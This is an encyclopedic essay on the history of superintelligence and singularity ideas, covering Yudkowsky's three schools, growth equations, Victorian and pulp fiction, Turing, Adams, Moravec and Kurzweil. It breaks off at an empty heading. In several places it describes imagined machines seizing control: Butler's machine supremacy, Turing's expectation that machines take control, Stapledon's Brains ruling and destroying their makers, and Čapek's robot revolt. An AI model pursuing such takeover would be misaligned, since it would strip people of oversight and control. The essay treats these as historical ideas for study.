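# History of the ideas of superintelligence and the technological singularity

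## What the terms mean, and three kinds of growth

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive domain. The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, caused by technology, after which the past is no longer much of a guide to the future. Both ideas have roots older than the electronic computer. Victorian essayists and early science-fiction writers imagined machines that would succeed humanity, and mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s gave the ideas something close to their modern form. By 2026 the heads of large AI companies were using the word "singularity" for events they believed they were living through.

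In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says Good may have been the first to state the essentials of this scenario.

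In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, which then does the same. This process underlies an intelligence explosion, but it can also happen without one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, and where the gains quickly fizzle out.

### Three claims under one name

People who use the word "singularity" often make quite different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

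The school of accelerating change holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring as much change as the last fifty will expect too little. In the strong form of this view, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the school's best-known advocate.

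Yudkowsky calls the second school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a world with smarter minds will be fundamentally different from anything before. Its strong claim is that predicting a smarter mind would require being at least as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable once such minds exist. Yudkowsky credits this view to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who set it out in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993).

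The third school is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the historical doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the second school, which rules out such forecasts, and the third, which expects progress to depart from the old trend once machines are doing the research.

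Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a machine smarter than any human arrives in the year projected from a chart of computer prices, serves its owners in ways they can foresee, and designs successors no faster than human engineers did. Then only the claim that change follows a predictable curve is true. Suppose instead that the machine arrives unexpectedly after decades of stagnation, its plans baffle everyone, and neither people nor the machine can build a better one. Then only the claim that prediction fails is true. In a third case, progress beforehand is just as erratic, but the machine builds a better machine in a month, which builds a better one in a week, and so on up to some physical limit. Its makers have given the whole line one fixed aim, to compute digits of pi, so anyone can predict what the best minds on Earth will be doing a century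 later. In this case, only the claim about an intelligence explosion is true.

Grouping the meanings of "singularity" into three is convenient but leaves some out. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine, but also found that most usage centers on accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Another meaning is the inflection point of an S-shaped curve, where progress is fastest and about to slow, which is nearly the opposite of an explosion. Yet another is literally infinite progress, which few writers, if any, consider plausible. Sandberg also observed that Vinge's essay mixes several meanings, so going back to that source does not settle what the term means.

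Later writers have dealt with the confusion in different ways. Bostrom dropped the word "singularity", objecting to its disparate senses and techno-utopian overtones, and wrote about an intelligence explosion instead. The philosopher David Thorstad kept the word but defined it more precisely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) requires a singularity hypothesis to name a quantity and to claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

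Public usage in 2026 is looser. In July, Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund to expect significant, rapid change. His speech is titled "Inside the Event Horizon", and in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) calls the present "the early stages of the singularity". His terms come from the second school, but his warning is closer to the first. The business press now uses the word in a similar way. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up, which could be true without an intelligence explosion.

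### One equation for growth

Talk of acceleration and of explosions is talk about growth, and a single equation covers most of the cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the amount of whatever is growing, such as population, economic output, knowledge or the capability of AI systems. The speed at which A grows is dA/dt, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent, which measures how strongly A feeds its own growth. When A doubles, the speed stays the same if p = 0, doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2.

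Thorstad points out that "accelerating" is ambiguous. If a quantity rises from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, the second increase is larger in absolute terms but the same in percentage terms. Percentage growth is the better measure. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p = 1, and rises if p is above 1.

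When p = 1, the equation becomes dA/A = k dt, and integrating both sides gives A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount. This is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. It can be slower than its reputation suggests. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years.

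With p = 2 the same method gives dA/A² = k dt, and so 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt. Let A and k both equal 1 at the start. Then

A = 1/(1 − t)

A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, and A becomes infinite at t = 1. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. Growth with p above 1 is called hyperbolic, after the shape of the curve.

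Nothing depends on the exponent being as large as 2. For any p above 1 the solution becomes infinite at the time

T = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p − 1))

which, with A₀ and k equal to 1, is just 1/(p − 1). An exponent of 1.5 puts the infinity at t = 2, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this family of curves in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), and recorded his surprise that merely setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. As the exponent comes down towards 1 the singularity recedes into the future, and it vanishes only at 1 exactly.

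Since kA₀^(p − 1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, T is 1 divided by the product of that rate and (p − 1). Something that grows at 2 percent a year today, with p = 2, would become infinite in 50 years. It would double in the first 25 years and pass a thousand times its present size about eighteen days before the end. With p = 1.1, it would become infinite in 500 years and reach a thousand times its present size after about 250, compared with almost 350 for exponential growth. For decades, growth with p = 1.1 would be very hard to tell apart from exponential growth in noisy data.

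### Between the exponential and the hyperbola

Superexponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential, but so are some curves that stay finite at every date. The standard example of these is doubly exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially.

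Double-exponential growth can arise in two simple ways. One is to keep p at 1 and let k rise exponentially. Kurzweil does this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), arguing that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially. The other is to make the feedback very slightly stronger than proportional, with the equation dA/dt = A(1 + ln A), where ln is the natural logarithm. Moravec gives the solution, starting from A = 1, as A = e^(e^t − 1). A becomes enormous but remains finite at every finite time.

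The table compares the three kinds of growth. Each starts at 1, and each starts at the same speed.

| Time t | Exponential, e^t | Doubly exponential, e^(e^t − 1) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |
| 3 | 20 | about 194 million | no value |

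At the halfway point the doubly exponential and hyperbolic columns are almost equal, so rising growth rates are weak evidence of a finite-time singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability, A, that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is superexponential but finite at every t. A reader who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would wrongly conclude that p was above 1 and that A would become infinite in a finite time.

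The range between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in finite time is narrow, at least within this family of equations. If the bracket in Moravec's equation is squared, giving dA/dt = A(1 + ln A)², the solution becomes infinite at t = 1 again.

### What an infinity in a model means

The technological singularity, in any of its three senses, is a claim about history, while a finite-time singularity is a property of an equation. The historical claim doesn't require anything to become infinite, since machines that improved machines at a very fast but steady exponential rate could leave human intelligence far behind. Sandberg regretted that the shared word "singularity" had led people to dismiss the historical idea as unphysical.

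Hardly anyone takes the infinities literally. Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models believes the quantity will become infinite, and Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take as marking the limits of where the theories apply. Infinities in growth models are usually read the same way. An infinity at time T normally means that something the model leaves out must take over before T.

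A model with an infinity in it can still be good. Suppose the true equation for a quantity A is dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1,000,000), so that A cannot pass one million. The extra term slows growth by one part in ten thousand when A is 100, and by only a tenth when A is 100,000. The simple hyperbolic model, dA/dt = A², is wrong about the end but describes the speed of growth well as A rises from 1 to 100,000. Ord defends hyperbolic models in much this way, arguing that they may fit for only a short time and still fit across a very large range of capability.

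The same reasoning leaves plenty of room for doubt. If the ceiling were 3 instead of one million, the early part of the curve would still look hyperbolic, but the quantity would not grow much. Thorstad argues that fast growth now is not evidence of fast growth across many orders of magnitude, since many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off. The equation cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because the ceiling depends on what is growing.

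Some infinities are harmless because of what A measures. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that average becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 percent.

### Landmarks

The entries for Butler and Turing are based on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a chronology of early arguments about dangerous machines. Ulam's recollection is in Sandberg's survey, and Thorstad discusses the population model.

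- 1863: Samuel Butler, in "Darwin among the Machines", predicts that machines will one day hold supremacy over the world.
- 1951: Alan Turing expects thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and, at some stage, to take control.
- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.
- 1960: Heinz von Foerster and colleagues publish a hyperbolic model of world population that reaches infinity in 2026.
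- 1965: I. J. Good defines the ultraintelligent machine and argues that it would set off an intelligence explosion.
- 1993: Vinge tells a symposium sponsored by NASA that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years.
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil brings accelerating change to a wide readership with *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the intelligence explosion a subject for academic philosophy and public debate.
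- 2026: Sam Altman and Jack Clark say publicly that the singularity has begun, and Toby Ord publishes his analysis of when growth can reach infinity.

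## Machine successors and superhuman minds in fiction and essays, 1863 to 1951

The idea of superintelligence combines two older ideas that writers developed separately for decades. The first, that machines evolve and will eventually surpass us, began with Victorian essayists, who treated it almost as a joke. The second is that a mind could be as far above ours as ours is above an animal's. Novelists who took up this idea imagined biological beings rather than machines.

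### Butler's argument

Samuel Butler was in his twenties and living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which came out in 1859. English writers had already noticed that machines could make machines. As Taylor and Dorin (2018) note in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, the narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) marvels at the sight in industrial Manchester. Butler connected the observation with evolution. He did so first in a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed on 13 June 1863. He returned to it at greater length in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Together the two texts give an argument with four premises:

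1. Machines vary, and people copy the variants that serve them best. Usefulness to humans does the work among machines that natural selection does among plants and animals. Butler even found a vestigial organ, the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once kept the heat off the table.
2. Machines change far faster than animals do. Butler measured the distance from the simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day.
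3. Machines are gaining a "self-regulating, self-acting power", and Butler expected it to do for them what intelligence does for people.
4. Humans serve as the machines' means of reproduction, and it pays them to keep improving the process.

Butler concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people might well be better off, since machines that needed humans to feed and mend them would have reason to treat humans kindly. He nevertheless recommended destroying every machine immediately. He added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

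The fourth premise looks the weakest, because steam engines don't produce other steam engines. In the letter, Butler granted that machines would depend on humans for the survival of their kind until they had reproductive organs of their own. He gave a better answer in *Erewhon*, where he pointed out that clover needs bees to breed, yet nobody denies that it reproduces. He also compared a complicated machine to "a city or society", since other machines have made most of its parts. On this view, the whole industrial system reproduces, and people help it do so as bees help clover.

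The first premise is more of a problem, because thousands of years of breeding animals such as dogs for usefulness have not given them power over people. In *Erewhon*, Butler argued that people keep paying for better machines because each purchase benefits them, and that the machines thus prey on the human preference for material over spiritual interests. He feared that people would grow feeble as machines made physical differences between them matter less. This plausibly explains how a society could become dependent on its machines, but a dependent society can still direct them. Butler needed the third premise to argue that machines would become supreme, and the self-regulating machines of his day offered little support for it.

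Butler's argument also leaves out recursive self-improvement, which matters a great deal to the later history. His machines help to manufacture other machines, but only humans design them.

### The reply in *Erewhon*, and the joke

After reading "The Book of the Machines", the Erewhonians in Butler's novel destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settled on that cut-off after long wrangling over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used. An opponent of the book argues that machines are limbs outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, and man is a "machinate mammal". On this view, machines give humans more and better limbs and are not a rival species to fear.

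Butler had tried out this view of machines as limbs in "Lucubratio Ebria", a letter that The Press published in 1865. He argued that machines increase people's physical and mental powers and also change the environment in which they grow up and evolve. This answers the case for machine supremacy only as long as people decide what the limbs do. A machine that regulated itself and had its own purposes would no longer be a limb in this sense.

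Butler disowned the argument in a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, six weeks after *Erewhon* appeared. He called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He said his real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by analogy from nature. He wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can make nonsense plausible. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted at the *Analogy* by calling the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

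This may not be the whole truth. Butler admired Darwin and was writing to him after reviewers had taken the chapters as mockery of his theory. Butler had also spent nine years on the material, rewriting his 1863 newspaper letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. In 1901 he recalled that a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view", had led him to the theory of heredity in his *Life and Habit*, which he believed to be sound. The second article was almost certainly "Lucubratio Ebria". If Butler was serious about either view, it was probably the view of machines as limbs.

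The argument's merit does not depend on his sincerity, but his disclaimer points to its main fault. Calling a factory a reproductive organ does not show that machines will compete with people as one species competes with another, which would take evidence about machines.

### Machines without keepers

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a learning machine to a debating club in Cambridge. Its brain consisted of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine came to associate one thing with another. Marshall supposed it might also build others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best at finding fuel would last longest, and natural selection "would thus be in full operation". This avoids the trouble with Butler's first premise, because Marshall's machines survive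 by looking after themselves rather than by pleasing an owner. Hardly anyone knew of the idea, because the paper was not published until 1994.

In George Eliot's essay *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), two friends argue about whether machines will always need people. Trost says that machines will take over drudgery and free human minds for higher things. He repeats the reply from *Erewhon* that machines are extensions of the human organism, that people must build and tend them, and that "when we cease, they cease". The narrator, Theophrastus, answers that if machines keep improving as Trost expects, they will need less and less tending, until some machine may eventually feed itself, repair itself and reproduce "by some process of fission or budding". Natural selection would then drive out humans, most of whom would already have become soft and stupid from long idleness.

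Eliot's main addition to Butler is that her machine successors do everything better than people did but have no consciousness. Theophrastus calls consciousness "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things" and pictures a planet of mute speeches and mute discussions, with nobody to enjoy the silence. Most modern definitions of superintelligence likewise concern what a system can do and leave open whether it feels anything.

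Butler suspected Eliot of copying from *Erewhon*, though her title points to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Like Butler, she was not committed to the prophecy, and at the end Theophrastus says of such ideas that "nobody really holds them". Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the essay as a parody of the way people write about the future. Theophrastus has seen a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He has heard of another that draws correct conclusions, and he immediately expects one that finds true premises. He is certain about what would follow if machines could breed, though vague about how they would come to do so. Small's reading fits the text, since Trost argues just as badly. If she is right, such speculation was familiar enough to parody by 1879.

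The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920, gave English the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh. They do most of the work of making new robots, while human fertility falls around the world. One of the company's scientists gives some of them feelings such as pain and irritability, and the robots come to despise their masters and revolt. The besieged humans can bargain only with the secret formula for living material. By the time the robots have won, the formula is gone. Their machines turn out only "bloody chunks of meat", and they cannot make more robots.

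Taylor and Dorin find that Čapek is the only writer in this tradition to engage seriously with human control over the machines' reproduction. His robots cannot multiply without the formula, but this limit saves no one because they can still kill people. The robots are not superintelligent and win by numbers and strength. Their failure to reconstruct the formula shows how far they are from the minds that later writers feared.

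### Machines that design machines

In Butler, Marshall and Eliot, better machines come from human inventors or from blind variation. Stories in American pulp magazines added machines that design their own successors. Taylor and Dorin think the first example may be "Automata", a story by the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in *Weird Tales* in 1929. Its self-reproducing machines plan their offspring and take over as the next stage of evolution.

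John W. Campbell, who later became the most influential editor in American science fiction, built the plot of *The Last Evolution* (1932) around machines that design better machines. The narrator, the last machine of its type in the solar system, remembers a time when people lived beside machines that could think and act independently. They lived on friendly terms, but according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, most people had declined into uselessness in a world with no work for them. When invaders arrive from another star, the machines design a far more intelligent machine to fight them. That machine leads to a still more advanced one, and the last in the series defeats the invaders after humanity has died out.

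In Campbell's story, one of the last two humans alive consoles himself that machines don't need thousands of years for each step of their evolution, and that a machine "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". Campbell has a reason for this speed that Butler lacked. A machine that understands its own design can change it deliberately, instead of waiting for useful accidents as animals must. The process would accelerate only if each round were quicker or more productive than the last, and Campbell never says why it should be.

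Campbell used the idea again in "The Machine" (1935). The inhabitants of a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that their intelligence decays and they begin to worship it, and it leaves when it sees the harm. The machines don't turn on their makers in either story, so Campbell had written about recursive self-improvement without revolt some thirty years before Good described an intelligence explosion.

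### Minds far above the human

The superhuman mind in J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) belongs to a human child. Victor Stott, the son of a famous cricketer, is born with an enormous head and an extraordinary intellect. As a small child he reads through an encyclopaedia in the library of a local landowner, Henry Challis, and finds its contents elementary. He can silence adults by looking at them. When Victor explains his view of the universe, Challis understands just enough to be repelled by it and cannot explain it to others. The boy dies in a pond, perhaps by accident, or perhaps killed by the local rector, who hated him.

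Beresford is interested in the distance between minds. Challis is learned and sympathetic but still cannot understand Victor, which is close to the claim of Yudkowsky's event-horizon school that lesser minds cannot foresee what a greater one will think. The novel also shows that a superior mind need not change the world. Victor has no allies, no tools and no way to make another like himself, and he leaves the world as he found it.

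In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a 1929 essay on the long-term future, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected people to replace more and more of the body with synthetic parts until only the brain remained, in a mechanical housing. These brains would link up to form compound minds. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end", he wrote, and mechanical man was the true continuation of evolution. He also imagined hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, that would repair themselves, build more globes and compete for sunlight until some left the solar system.

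Bernal saw machines as the next stage of humanity, so his answer to Butler greatly expands the reply about limbs. He did not want artificial life to evolve freely except in experiments. He thought the most serious obstacle was psychological, because people already hated mechanization and might refuse to go further. He therefore thought humanity might split, with one branch staying natural and the other following science and machinery. He imagined the natural branch living on an Earth that had become a kind of human zoo, run so cleverly that they would not notice.

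*Last and First Men* (1930), by the British philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon, follows eighteen human species over two billion years. The third species, gifted at breeding living things, sets out to produce pure intelligence and grows a brain that fills a building, with machinery to keep it alive. This first Great Brain helps to produce others, and together they become the fourth species. The Brains advise their makers, then rule them, and finally destroy most of them. Eventually they find that, with hardly any body or feeling, they cannot understand what makes anything worth wanting, so they design a fifth species that has both.

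Stapledon's brains have much of what later writers would call superintelligence. People build them on purpose, and they surpass their builders, seize control and design their successors. He also suggests that great intellect may come with poor judgement about what matters. But his story has no intelligence explosion. The advances come ages apart, and the brains reach a limit in their own design that further thought does not remove.

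The table compares these works. "Self-improvement" here means that the superior beings deliberately improve themselves or design their successors, and "acceleration" means that change speeds up.

| Work | Superior intellect | Machine body | Self-improvement | Acceleration | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Yes, in time | Yes | No, people improve the machines | Fast change, no clear rise in pace | Yes, gradually |
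| Eliot, 1879 | Superior performance without consciousness | Yes | No, the machines evolve | A hint: each invention helps the next | Yes, humans die out |
| Beresford, 1911 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Čapek, 1920 | No | Artificial flesh | No | No | Yes, by revolt |
| Bernal, 1929 | Yes, through linked brains | Yes, around a living brain | Yes, people rebuild themselves | No | Possible for those who stay natural |
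| Stapledon, 1930 | Yes | No, a living brain with machine support | Yes | No | Yes |
| Campbell, 1932 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Great leaps overnight, no stated rise in pace | No revolt; invaders threaten humanity |

### Turing's heretical theory

In 1951 Alan Turing applied Butler's conclusion to electronic computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would follow. He expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had begun, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen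 their wits by talking to one another. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing had known Butler's novel since his teens, and his mother wondered whether it had first set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, traces its influence through Turing's work, including his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which lists "The Book of the Machines" in its bibliography. There Turing proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Humans do the selecting, as they do in Butler, but they now select for intelligence. Turing hoped the process would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter can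 use intelligence to pick out improvements without waiting to see what survives.

Turing's 1951 talk includes superior intellect, a machine body and the loss of human control. Self-improvement appears only in a weak form, as machines that learn from conversation. Turing does not suggest that they would design better machines, a step on which his wartime colleague I. J. Good would build an argument in 1965. Turing also had a longer timescale in mind than the talk suggests. In another BBC broadcast that year, he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly be "within the next millennium".

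As with Butler, readers disagree about how much of this was a joke. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that the broadcasts' vision of the future was "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher, argued in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) that Turing was gently mocking people's fear of runaway machines, though she granted the humour had a serious edge. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges saw a polite English humour that muted Turing's radicalism, and elsewhere a touch of Frankenstein, "the proud irresponsibility of pure science".

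Gonçalves thinks all of them underrate Turing. He reads the talk as satire aimed at the intellectuals who valued human superiority because their own standing rested on it. Turing hoped that machines, each brought up by an individual owner, would take over work that counted as intellectual and so spread power more widely. Gonçalves's best evidence is that Turing made the same case every year from 1947 to 1951, and not only on the radio. In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed an "unwillingness to admit" rivals in intellectual power among the objections to intelligent machinery, and dismissed it as purely emotional.

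That record makes it hard to believe that Turing was joking about whether such machines were possible. The political hopes are less certain, because Gonçalves infers them from asides and from Turing's tone. Denis Williams, a friend from Cambridge, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", and the broadcast that mentions the next millennium reads that way. In it, Turing compared the prospect of being overtaken to the danger of being superseded by the pig or the rat, and then said that it "can give us anxiety".

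## Accelerating change: from Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

Samuel Butler thought machines were changing far faster than animals, but he did not try to work out a rate. The American historian Henry Adams tried to do so in an essay dated 1 January 1909. Adams was an early proponent of the claim that technical change as a whole speeds up along a regular curve. This claim is stronger than the observation that recent centuries have seen more technical change than earlier ones, or that one technology, such as the steam engine, has improved quickly. Its defenders need a way to measure technical change as a whole and a reason to think the curve will continue.

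### Adams's phases

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) supposed that human thought changes phase abruptly, much as water turns to ice or steam at definite temperatures and pressures. He dated a Mechanical Phase from 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon, to about 1900, by which time electricity and radium had upset the old physics. He estimated that the power available to society had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold rise.

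Adams then borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. Under this law, each phase moves, on average, at the square of the previous phase's speed, and he assumed that it lasts only the square root of the previous phase's duration.

| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, about 17.3 (Adams has 17.5) | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, about 4.2 (Adams has 4) | 1921 |

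Adams calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He also tried a Mechanical Phase of 400 years, ending in 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half years, moving the limit to about 2025.

The arithmetic is right, apart from the rounding, but the rule has a serious fault. Its results depend on the unit of time, and nothing in history makes the year the right unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would last five years. If the calculation is done in centuries, the square root of 3 is 1.73, so the same phase would last 173 years.

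The series doesn't end in 1921, either. Adams reached an end only by stopping at the fourth phase. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so the four-year phase should lead to phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then to an endless succession of phases slightly longer than a year. In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins proposed a series that does have a limit. He expected great changes of world view in 2021, 2045 and 2051. The gaps are 24 and 6 years, and if each gap is a quarter of the last, infinitely many changes fit in before 2053, the limit Hawkins gave.

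Adams left it to physicists to find the proper formula and values. He was also unsure what would follow the last phase. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale".

### Computing power and the brain

Hans Moravec measured change by the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys, which anyone could check from year to year, whereas Adams had no such measure. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec extended the historical trend to the point where a cheap machine would match the human brain.

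Moravec based his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. He explained the calculation most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

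Moravec's figures changed over the years, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Forecast for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | The retina, scaled up to the brain | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
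| 1998 | The retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | Cheap machines in the 2020s |

The scaling from retina to brain is shaky. By the 1998 paper's own figures, the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so scaling by volume gives an estimate a hundred times higher than scaling by neuron count. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent measure of how efficiently Kasparov used his brain.

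But even a large error moves the date very little. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was by the late 1990s, a hundredfold mistake shifts the date by less than seven years. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues and whether programs keep up with the hardware.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed, citing robot vision, where computers that ran a million instructions a second could track a white line and those a hundred times faster could follow a road. His examples show that hardware had held some programs back, but they cannot show that enough hardware will produce the ideas that are still missing.

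### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and explained it at length in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He applies it to both biological and technological evolution. He argues that each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so progress grows exponentially. Growing investment also raises the rate of exponential growth, making the growth doubly exponential.

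Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. In his account, exponential growth continues because a new method takes over. Computing had already moved through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

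Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers, showing the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The double exponential curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data rises from one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 to about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000. The solution he prints mistakenly has the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth than a double exponential. This error does not damage the argument, because the equations he starts from do give a double exponential.

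Kurzweil's claim about progress in general has a looser basis. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives roughly this figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. More importantly, nobody has a unit for measuring a year of progress. Computing per dollar is measurable, but it covers only one technology, and a thousandfold gain in computing need not bring a thousandfold gain in medicine or transport.

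### 2029, 2045 and infinity

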